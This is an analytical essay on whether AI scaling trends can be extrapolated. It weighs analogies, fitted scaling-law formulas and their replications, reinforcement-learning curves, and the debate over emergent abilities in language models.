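The encyclopedia gives an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge this guess by Bartha's method, we list what the proof for rectangles uses and check whether boxes are known to lack any of it, rather than asking how much boxes resemble rectangles overall.

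The ladder analogy fails the test of prior association when it is used to argue that scaling will fall short of general intelligence, because steady growth isn't what keeps a column from reaching the moon. A column built to reach a roof 20 metres up follows the same power law and reaches it, so the two positive rows of the table have no connection with the last one. A critic could repair the argument by finding a property of neural networks that limits them as strength limits steel, but that would be a direct argument about neural networks and wouldn't need the ladder.

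The analogy gives much better support to the more modest conclusion that a smooth record can hide a limit. The prior association is clear, because the column's height doesn't depend on the strength of the steel until the column gives way, so we can't infer the limit from the record of heights. This association could also generalize to scaling curves, since nobody has shown that loss will never depend on anything beyond the few quantities in a scaling law.

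The differences in the table don't undermine the modest conclusion, but they affect how far we should take it. In one respect the projection for AI is weaker than the projection for the column, because it needs a bridge premise. The builder doesn't need one, since height is the goal itself. The row about new abilities favours supporters of scaling. A 3-kilometre column differs from a 3-metre one only in length, but a method that changes in kind as it grows might reach a goal that its early results didn't suggest.

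The encyclopedia also distinguishes two senses in which a conclusion can be called plausible. It may have a certain probability, or it may only pass a first screening and deserve investigation. The ladder analogy makes a hidden limit plausible in the second sense, which can be useful. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and wondered whether it shared a thirteenth, the attraction to metal points. He wrote "Let the experiment be made" without trying to calculate how probable the twelve made the thirteenth.

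The philosopher John Norton would go further. He thinks no general rule of analogy exists, and that each inference depends on a particular fact that covers both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing sunlight and inferred that they were mountains, because light and shadow work the same way on the moon as on the Earth. No comparable fact is known to cover both steel columns and neural networks. On Norton's view, the ladder analogy therefore gives no support to the prediction that scaling will fail.

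### A bigger primate brain

Analogies in favour of gradual progress should have to pass the same test. A reader commenting on Brooks's essay offers organic chemistry as an example. People once believed that the molecules of living things needed a vital force, but chemists learned to make more and more of them. The commenter also points out that many useful systems lie between today's AI and human-level AI, whereas there is only empty space between the Earth and the moon. This is a good objection to the ladder image. But it leaves open whether the existing method can produce the whole series of systems, up to human-level AI, and organic chemists didn't make their progress by scaling up a single reaction.

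The human brain is a more serious case, because something like general intelligence may have come from enlarging one design. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count the neurons in the brains of different species. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain. Only the total number of neurons stands out, because it is higher than in any other primate. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that people have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans. It also gives the inference that our superior abilities "might simply reflect" that number, which is what interests supporters of scaling.

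The elephant is a problem for the hypothesis that animals with more neurons are more intelligent. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human average. But 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, which leaves only about 6 billion for everything else. So the total number of neurons can't explain intelligence by itself. One can save the hypothesis by counting only the neurons in the cerebral cortex, but then it also matters where the neurons are added.

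Relative brain size doesn't reliably predict ability either. The encephalization quotient compares a species' brain size with its body size, and is about seven for humans measured against other mammals. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* argues that the quotient doesn't explain the difference in ability between capuchins and gorillas.

The proportions of the brain's parts may matter as well. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates, according to figures in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. This could be evidence that the human brain is more than an enlarged ape brain, or it could be part of a trend in which the prefrontal share rises as primate brains get bigger. Either way, the parts didn't all grow at the same rate,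 so the human brain is a looser case of "one recipe, only larger" than it first appears.

Different orders of mammals also follow different scaling rules. Primates pack more neurons into the same volume than other mammals do, so their brains can gain neurons without becoming impossibly large. If the analogy holds, it suggests that scale works once you have the right design. Supporters of scaling accept this because they think the field has already found a design that scales well, as the primate brain does. Critics can answer that the current design may scale poorly, as the rodent brain does, and the analogy can't settle which side is right.

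Humans have three times as many neurons as gorillas, but on Gwern's formula, three times the compute removes only about 5% of the loss, and nine times removes about 10%. Either small changes in scale can bring enormous changes in ability, or something besides scale contributed to the difference between gorillas and people.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich suggests that this something is culture. People inherit tools, techniques and ideas that no single person could have worked out alone, so much of what looks like individual intelligence comes from many earlier generations. The review *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* attributes the growth of the human brain to nested cycles that reinforce one another, some within the individual and others across generations. If that's right, the difference can't be due to the number of neurons alone.

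Supporters of scaling can reasonably reply that a language model trains on what people have written, so it receives a large share of that culture ready-made. This answers the objection about inheritance, but leaves open whether the model could add to the culture, as people do.

So the brain analogy only partly meets Bartha's conditions. The association between neuron count and ability is real but loose, and it comes from comparing living species, because nobody can enlarge a gorilla's brain and observe the effect. Extending it to artificial networks requires the bridge premise again. Still, the brain is a useful contrast to the column. If the reports of scaling rules are right, enlarging a design can sometimes make it far more capable, and a critic who relies on the ladder analogy should address the primate evidence.

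### One curve, many machines

People who defend projection also point to technological trends that have outlasted every machine that contributed to them, and speed is the classic example. *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, a 1961 essay by the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine, describes a curve that members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew in 1953 to show the highest speed people had reached, from walking through horses, ships and trains to aircraft. Trains went from 10 miles an hour in 1830 to 128 in 1905. Aircraft went from about 30 miles an hour in 1903 to twice the speed of sound by the early 1950s, where their progress began to flatten.

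Stine noticed that the curve for each kind of vehicle rises sharply when the vehicle is new and then levels off near its practical limit, while the curve drawn over all of them keeps getting steeper. Stine says the officers used this overall curve in 1953 to predict that something would reach orbital speed late in 1957. Sputnik did so in October of that year.

The forecast would be impressive, but Stine's word is weak evidence for it. He told the story after Sputnik, and he worked closely with a former chief of the same office, which put him in a good position to know but also gave him some reason to be generous. The officers also didn't have to trust the curve blindly. Ballistic missiles already existed in 1953, and anyone following them could see what might come after the aeroplane.

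The curve's other predictions are easier to check. Stine extended it to conclude that manned vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and he worried that this might be too cautious. The trend curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where an exponential would be a straight line, and he took it to reach infinity on a definite date. He did not know how a vehicle could do this, so he concluded that a major scientific breakthrough must be coming. By the same reasoning, a single person in 1981 would control as much energy as the sun gives off, and people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

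A succession of technologies can have real causes behind it. People want to travel faster, so when one kind of engine reaches its limit, somebody has a reason to pay for the next. The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick therefore seems too harsh when he calls these trend curves "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories" in *STINE* (1997), a mailing-list post. In *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001), the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge describes long technological trends as usually "a superposition of saturating curves", with one taking over as another fades. But such a trend continues only if there is a next technology and someone is willing to pay for it.

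Aircraft show how both kinds of forecaster can be wrong. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record rose by an average of 16 miles an hour each year until just before 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, made 19 years' worth of progress at once. From then until 1965 it rose by 129 miles an hour each year. Anyone who extended the trend in 1955 would have guessed far too low, while extending it in 1965 would have added another 6,450 miles an hour over the next 50 years. The record is still only about 2,200 miles an hour. According to Astral Codex Ten, three or four generations of technology had each replaced the last when it reached its limit, and then nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop another.

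The curve for one method and the curve over a succession of methods therefore need different evidence. A single method keeps the same mechanism as it grows, and if we understand that mechanism we can sometimes calculate where the method will fail, as with the column. A succession of methods has no single mechanism, and its progress depends on inventors, buyers and what is physically possible. It can continue past the limit of any one method, so neither the ladder argument nor the scaling law of today's method has much bearing on it.

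The amount of evidence differs too. A scaling law can rest on hundreds of trained models spanning many orders of magnitude. A curve over a succession of methods rests only on the times a new method replaced an old one, however many points the graph has. For speed, Broderick counts four or five trajectories. For language models, Abram lists three training methods, which gives two replacements.

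## How far can the fitted curves be trusted?

A single method at least provides plenty of points to fit. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformers are the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and most language models since. The training sets ranged from 22 million to about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

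When only one resource was in short supply, the loss L fell as a power of that resource:

- L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens
- L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days, with the best model size for each budget

Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by 5%. The law relating loss to compute held over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

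This strongly supports the fit premise, but the lines are straight partly because of what Kaplan and colleagues left out. They didn't count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, because including them made the trend messier. They also excluded single-layer networks, because the compute curve has a visible lump where the best network changes from one layer to two. Both choices are reasonable, but the lump is a real departure from the power law. It looks harmless only because it occurs at the bottom of the range, and nobody wants to build networks that small.

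### A smooth curve for the wrong recipe

Kaplan and colleagues also used their curves to recommend that developers who increased their compute tenfold make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly followed this advice, and several of the largest models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of their size.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in the same proportion, so with ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times as large.

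Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took losses from partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were worse than they would have been in a run planned to stop at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They also used larger models. Most of Kaplan's had fewer than 500 million parameters, and many had fewer than 100 million.

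"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its advice on balancing model size and training data by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

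The 2020 curve was smooth over many orders of magnitude but described an inefficient recipe, and no one could have told this from its shape. As with the early forecast for the MATH benchmark, the mistake made the projection too pessimistic.

### The formula term by term

Kaplan's laws have no floor, so they eventually predict a loss of zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that has one:

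L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains because even an ideal predictor can't know whether a writer will choose "big" or "large". The second term, A/N^α, is the loss added by having only N parameters, because a finite network can't represent the ideal predictor exactly. The third, B/D^β, is the loss added by training on only D tokens, and so for a limited number of steps.

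Because the terms are added together, a bigger network can't fully make up for a shortage of text. As N grows, the second term approaches zero and the loss approaches E + B/D^β.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, ten times the parameters cuts the second term to 46% of its size, and ten times the text cuts the third to 52%, but neither changes the floor, E.

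### The replication

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the underlying data, so they recovered 245 points from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They excluded five models that had seen fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and had unusually high losses. Fitting the same formula to the other 240 gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

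Two mistakes explained most of the difference. The published β of 0.28 was rounded from 0.2849, which alone inflates the third term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program was also supposed to adjust the constants until the errors stopped shrinking, but it stopped too soon, as one of Hoffmann's lead co-authors confirmed. Its error bars were so narrow that, by the replication's estimate, they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

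The table gives the loss from each set of constants, without the rounding:

| Parameters and tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion and 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion and 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| No limit on either | 1.69 | 1.82 |

For Chinchilla, the original constants give a loss of 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142, and the replication's give 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075. The two fits agree to within a thousandth in the first row, which is inside the range of the experiments. Chinchilla is outside that range, at more than four times the size of the largest model in the fit. At larger scales, the gap widens toward the difference between the two floors.

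Anyone projecting the curve to a distant goal needs to know how much compute a given loss will take. The curve is so flat that a small error in loss, such as the gap of 0.08 (only 4%) at a loss of about 1.85, becomes an enormous error in compute. If a developer enlarges Chinchilla's size and training text by the same factor, reaching a loss of 1.85 takes about 12 times Chinchilla's compute under the original constants and about 6,500 times under the replication's. Reaching 1.80 takes about 150 times Chinchilla's compute under the original constants, but no amount is enough under the replication's, because 1.80 is below the replication's floor.

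The comparison is a little unfair because one fit corrected an error in the other. The correction also left the main practical advice unchanged. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones gave about 20, which matches the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had found by other methods and used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this ratio is fairly robust to such discrepancies. Still, an influential formula had the wrong floor for two years, and few people had reason to notice because it predicted losses well within the range it was fitted to.

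### Curves that fit equally well

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested whether a properly computed fit still leaves this ambiguity. They used four "scaling ladders", which are sets of real training runs with models of increasing size. For each ladder, they ran the standard fitting procedure, which starts the search from 3,125 guesses and keeps the best result. Then they looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data.

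Any of these curves could have been the published scaling law, yet they spread far apart. Depending on the ladder, reaching the same loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute under the most pessimistic curve as under the most optimistic one.

Some of this spread comes from imperfect searching. The standard procedure's fits had errors 2% to 180% above the smallest possible. To separate this cause from ambiguity in the data, Mlodozeniec and Frei built a search that is guaranteed to find the best fit. It divides the space of possible constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error that any point in a box could have, and discards each box that can't beat the best fit so far. On artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75 in compute, and better software won't remove that ambiguity because it comes from the data.

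A long extrapolation from a single curve can turn out to be right. One of the four ladders comes from Delphi, a 2026 project whose report is titled *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit*. But a close fit to the existing data isn't enough to tell beforehand which curve will be right.

All those curves share one formula, and the formula itself is open to question. In Hoffmann's version, the benefit of more text doesn't depend on the size of the network. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, checked this on a public set of 404 training runs and found that it is false. Increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. They therefore added one constant, k:

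L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This is Hoffmann's formula when k = 1. For any other value of k, the effect of more text depends on the network's size. The change helps most when network size and the amount of text are badly out of balance, as they were in the five models that Epoch AI excluded.

The new formula is probably the better one. Videau and colleagues also trained a grid of 134 models of their own, fitted both formulas to most of it, and predicted the results of three further runs that used about ten times the compute of the grid's largest model. The old formula missed by 5.2% on average and the new one by 0.7%. On the public data, the new formula was only slightly better at the far end, with an error of 2.3% on seven runs, compared with 2.5% for the old one.

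The old formula explained more than 99% of the variation among held-out models inside the grid, but it was off by 5% when extrapolated to ten times the compute. At a loss of 2, that error is 0.1, about as much as Chinchilla's loss would fall with ten times the parameters and ten times the text. The error was therefore about as large as the improvement the formula was supposed to predict.

The choice of formula also affects the recommended number of tokens per parameter. Videau and colleagues find that, at the scale of the largest current models, this number differs by a factor of 100 between the two formulas. The Chinchilla ratio may therefore change with the formula, even if it is robust to how carefully someone fits the old one.

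None of these experiments reaches the scale of frontier models. The largest run in the public grid used about 4 × 10^21 operations, while GPT-4 used at least 2,000 times as many, according to the estimates Aschenbrenner cites. There is good published evidence for the continuation premise over one or two more orders of magnitude of compute, but by Gwern's formula, halving the loss would take more than six.

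### Ceilings that nobody can see yet

Critics often say that an exponential trend is really an S-curve. They may well be right, but the early data can't settle it. In the table below, three quantities start at 1 and at first double at every step. One is a true exponential, and the other two are S-curves (logistic curves) with ceilings of a thousand and a million.

| Step | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
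|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After five doublings, the S-curve with the lower ceiling is 3% below the exponential. Ordinary measurement error would hide that gap, even though the two S-curves' ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand.

These numbers arise because an S-curve of this type, when it has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, is about the same percentage below the exponential. If measurements are accurate to 5%, nobody can detect the bend until the curve has reached about 5% of its ceiling, when the ceiling is little more than four doublings away. A critic who calls a trend an S-curve in its early stages therefore can't say when it will level off without other information, and a supporter can't use the lack of a bend to show that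 the ceiling is far away.

The same difficulty applies to loss, which falls towards a floor instead of rising towards a ceiling. The floor is hard to estimate while the other terms in the fitted curve are still large. At 1 billion parameters, the terms for model size and data add up to more than 0.7, which is why floors of 1.69 and 1.82 could both give a loss of 2.53.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that scaling laws are highly predictive "at least for a limited extrapolation range". They expect that if AI systems speed up AI research, friction will bend the resulting growth into an S-curve long before it becomes infinite, as usually happens in nature, but they write that the point where this begins is unknown.

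### Broken scaling laws

A curve can also change direction without being near a floor or a ceiling. Caballero and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), proposed a formula made of several power laws joined smoothly together. With one break it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here x is the scale and y is the error. Well below the break at x = d, the last factor is close to 1, and y − a falls as x^(−c₀). Well above the break, it falls as x^(−(c₀ + c₁)). The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and each further break adds another factor of the same form.

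Such a curve can give very little warning before it breaks. With a = 0, c₀ = 0.05 (Kaplan's exponent for compute), c₁ = −0.05 and f = 0.25, the error falls as a power law up to the break and is flat after it. At half the scale of the break, the curve is only 0.08% above the old power law. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point. That is nearly 1% of a loss of 2.5, or about ten times that deviation from the power law. At a hundred times the scale of the break, the error predicted by the old power law is about a fifth too low.

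This case is invented, like the steel column, and a break can also make the curve steeper. The lump that Kaplan and colleagues left out is a small, real break. Hoffmann and colleagues also found a slight curvature in their data, so lines through the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs had different slopes. They left the curvature out of their fits and suggested it for future work.

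Caballero and colleagues concede that their formula can match any smooth curve if it has enough segments, so a close fit alone is unimpressive. They put more weight on their finding that it extrapolates well and usually needs few breaks between segments. But a formula can only include a break that has at least begun to appear in the data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) treats such extrapolations as inherently uncertain, so it estimates a range of possible continuations instead of a single curve. Giving a range seems more honest, though the range still depends on which kinds of curve the researchers thought likely beforehand.

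### Does any theory say where the curve ends?

If researchers knew why loss follows a power law, they might also know when it will stop doing so. Kaplan and colleagues admitted in 2020 that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. Without that understanding, they wrote of the laws, "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted".

They did mention a rough interpretation, which Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, including Kaplan, later developed. Suppose a model predicts each new case from the most similar cases it has seen, and the cases differ in d independent features. Halving the typical distance to the nearest known case takes twice as many examples if d = 1, four times as many if d = 2, and 2^d times as many in general. If the error is proportional to that distance, it falls as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of examples, so the exponent is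 the inverse of the number of relevant features.

This explains why the exponents are small, since language varies in many ways. The numbers are less convincing. Kaplan's exponent for data, 0.095, implies between 10 and 11 features, while the replication's 0.37 implies fewer than 3. Most of the difference comes from whether the formula has a floor, so any conclusion about the structure of language drawn from an exponent is as ambiguous as the fit.

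Eric Michaud and colleagues explain the power law in another way, by treating knowledge as a long list of separate pieces that a model learns in order of usefulness. Suppose the k-th piece lowers the loss by an amount proportional to k^(−1.3). After the model has learned n pieces, the further reduction available from an endless list is proportional to n^(−0.3), which is a power law. If the list is finite, the loss follows the same power law with a different constant added, so a fit with a free floor matches equally well in both cases. The loss on a finite list will keep falling along the fitted curve until the model has learned every piece, and then it will stop above the fitted floor.

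Hoffmann and colleagues also had theory behind their formula. Results for simpler networks and for training in general suggested exponents of about one half, but Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.34 and 0.28. They took this as a reason to look for better models and training methods, which might raise the exponents. Under the strong claim, adopting such improvements would already count as a change of recipe.

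Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their scaling laws contradicted one another, and used the contradiction to estimate where the curves must end. On their recipe, the amount of training text grew only as about C^0.26, where C is compute. The law for data then allowed the loss to fall no faster than about C^(−0.03), but the law for compute had it falling as C^(−0.05), so the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They put the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, give or take a factor of ten in the scales. They conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there.

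That much compute is about 9 × 10^23 operations, and the estimates for GPT-4 are roughly 10 to 45 times higher. By then the contradiction had mostly gone away. When text grows as the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the law for data allows the loss to fall as about C^(−0.048), almost as fast as the compute law requires. The predicted end of the curve had been, in large part, the end of a bad way to divide the budget. (The 1.7 looks like Hoffmann's floor of 1.69, but the two numbers come from different text split into different tokens, so the match means little.)

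The theories offer reasons to expect a power law and some idea of its slope. None of them gives the scale at which the power law stops holding, and the continuation premise depends on that scale.

### The curves for reinforcement learning

The curves discussed so far are for pretraining. Since 2024 developers have also spent heavily on reinforcement learning, but the published curves for it are fewer and much less detailed. They show scores, rather than loss, on tasks with checkable answers.

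When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of the model's scores on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. One shows the effect of more reinforcement learning, and the other of more inference compute, which lets the model reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but each covers about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, the score rose from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning and from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute.

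The two gains are easier to compare as odds. Reinforcement learning's rise from 33% to 66% moves the odds of a correct answer from about 1:2 to 2:1, a fourfold increase. Inference's rise from 20% to 80% moves them from 1:4 to 4:1, a sixteenfold increase. If the odds keep growing at the same rate, reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times the compute for the gain that inference gets from 100 times. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this. As reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold, the score rose from about 26% to 88%, which is about a twentyfold increase in the odds.

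Reinforcement learning was still cheap to scale up at first because it used so little compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can multiply that amount by ten and raise the total training cost by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached this point. Developers therefore can't repeat the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 at the same cost, and it would be a mistake to project those gains forward at a steady rate of spending.

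Comparisons with pretraining are much rougher. Some estimates suggest that increasing pretraining compute a hundredfold helps about as much as increasing inference compute a thousandfold. If reinforcement learning and inference compare as they do in the o1 charts, matching that gain with reinforcement learning alone would take a millionfold increase in its compute. This figure combines two loose estimates, and both could be far off for tasks other than competition mathematics.

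A score can't go above 100%, so these curves have to flatten even if the model keeps getting better at mathematics. The method may also have a lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues (2025) fit S-curves to reinforcement learning with the ceiling as one of the constants, which makes the possible limit explicit. But the ceiling is as hard to estimate here as anywhere else. An S-curve with a ceiling of 80% and one with a ceiling of 100% can both pass through 33% and 66% on OpenAI's first chart. Halfway between those points, the curves differ by about 2 percentage points, which is less than the nearly 7 points that one question is worth on a 15-question AIME paper. After another hundredfold increase in compute, they would give about 78% and 88%. o3's score of 88% is evidence against the lower ceiling, although o3 was a newer model and took a different edition of the exam.

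## Does improvement on the curve mean more general ability?

Even a trustworthy loss curve can't be projected to general intelligence without the bridge premise that lower loss brings more general ability. Marcus disputes this premise in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), arguing that predicting words is not comprehension.

One of his examples is a story that he and the computer scientist Ernie Davis gave GPT-3 to finish. Someone absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and is very thirsty. GPT-3 had the person drink the juice and die. This is a fairly likely ending for a piece of text, since people in stories who sniff a suspicious drink often come to harm. A model could predict such stories well without knowing that grape juice is harmless.

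The objection is hard to test in this form, because Marcus offers no measure of comprehension, so no score could count against him. In his 2024 review, Marcus called it "still true, and increasingly acknowledged", but said he would soften the essay's title to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all. This milder claim is easier to check. If abilities improve separately, a falling loss might bring some and never others, but the bridge premise is much more plausible if they improve together.

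### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper plots published scores on each task against training compute for several families of models. On many tasks, the score stayed at chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose well above it.

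Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers is one example. GPT-3's score stayed close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 operations. So the threshold depends on the family of models as well as on the task.

The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a different kind of model of about the same size. But Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, beat chance once it had 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute. So a failure of the current model doesn't necessarily mean the method has reached its limit.

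Marcus also cited reports that models larger than GPT-3 were faltering on truthfulness. But the largest version of Gopher scored more than 20% above chance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that its designers chose because GPT-3 models got them wrong.

These jumps support the bridge premise, since larger models do gain abilities that smaller ones lack, but they also make it much harder to use. If a score stays at chance until the threshold, results from small models can't show whether the ability will ever appear. Wei, Tay and colleagues found dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200, on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored no better than chance. A supporter of the premise can call each of these tasks a candidate for the next jump, and no result at today's scale could prove the supporter wrong.

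### Thirty steps in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, answered that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires 30 correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^30. Raising p from 90% to 99% therefore raises the model's chance of completing the task from about 4% to about 74%.

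| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 59% | 4% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 97% | 74% |

A model can therefore improve steadily at each step of a task while its score on the whole task stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests make the rise look even more abrupt. At 80% per step, the model completes the 30-step task about once in 800 attempts, so it would score exactly zero on a 100-question test 88% of the time.

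Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The larger models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when the researchers counted only perfect answers, but the improvement was smooth when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. They also generated more test questions, which showed that even the smallest model did better than chance.

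They then looked at the jumps that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% came from two all-or-nothing scores, one for matching the right answer exactly and one for ranking the right option first. They had LaMDA's full outputs, so they rescored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the right answer. With that score, LaMDA's jumps disappeared. They also deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

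Wei and his co-authors had partly foreseen this. They wrote that scoring only exact matches may disguise gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that models' loss on the right answer was falling while their scores were still at chance. But they added that this finding doesn't let anyone predict the scale at which scores will rise.

That reservation matters more for the projection than the question of what to call a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score and grows steadily on a finer one. Someone who needs all 30 steps done has little use for a model that gets 27 of them right, so the harsh score is often the one that matters in practice. Forecasting it takes the accuracy per step, the number of steps and some idea of whether the model can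 catch its own mistakes. (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that errors aren't really independent.)

The overall loss on text supplies none of these. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% per step cuts the loss on each step about tenfold, from 0.105 to 0.010. By Gwern's formula, a tenfold cut in the loss on ordinary text would take nearly 10^21 times the compute. Accuracy on arithmetic must have improved far faster than that, or GPT-3 would never have learned to add. So the average over all text combines very different rates of progress on different tasks, and we can't tell from its curve which tasks will improve quickly.

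The same calculation explains how modest gains can greatly lengthen a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. If every step carries the same risk of failure, cutting that risk tenfold lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

Some jumps in performance remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested models at intermediate stages of training on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score, performance started to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. This ties ability directly to loss, as the bridge premise requires, but the threshold can be identified only once a model has crossed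 it.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, such as word length and the variety of words a model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. Part of its evidence comes from changes during a single training run, which are not the same as differences between small and large models. The review leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

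### Forecasting a test score

A good forecast of a test score would be better evidence for the bridge premise than any argument about jumps. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered a forecast of how often the model would solve the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The forecast was based only on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

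OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

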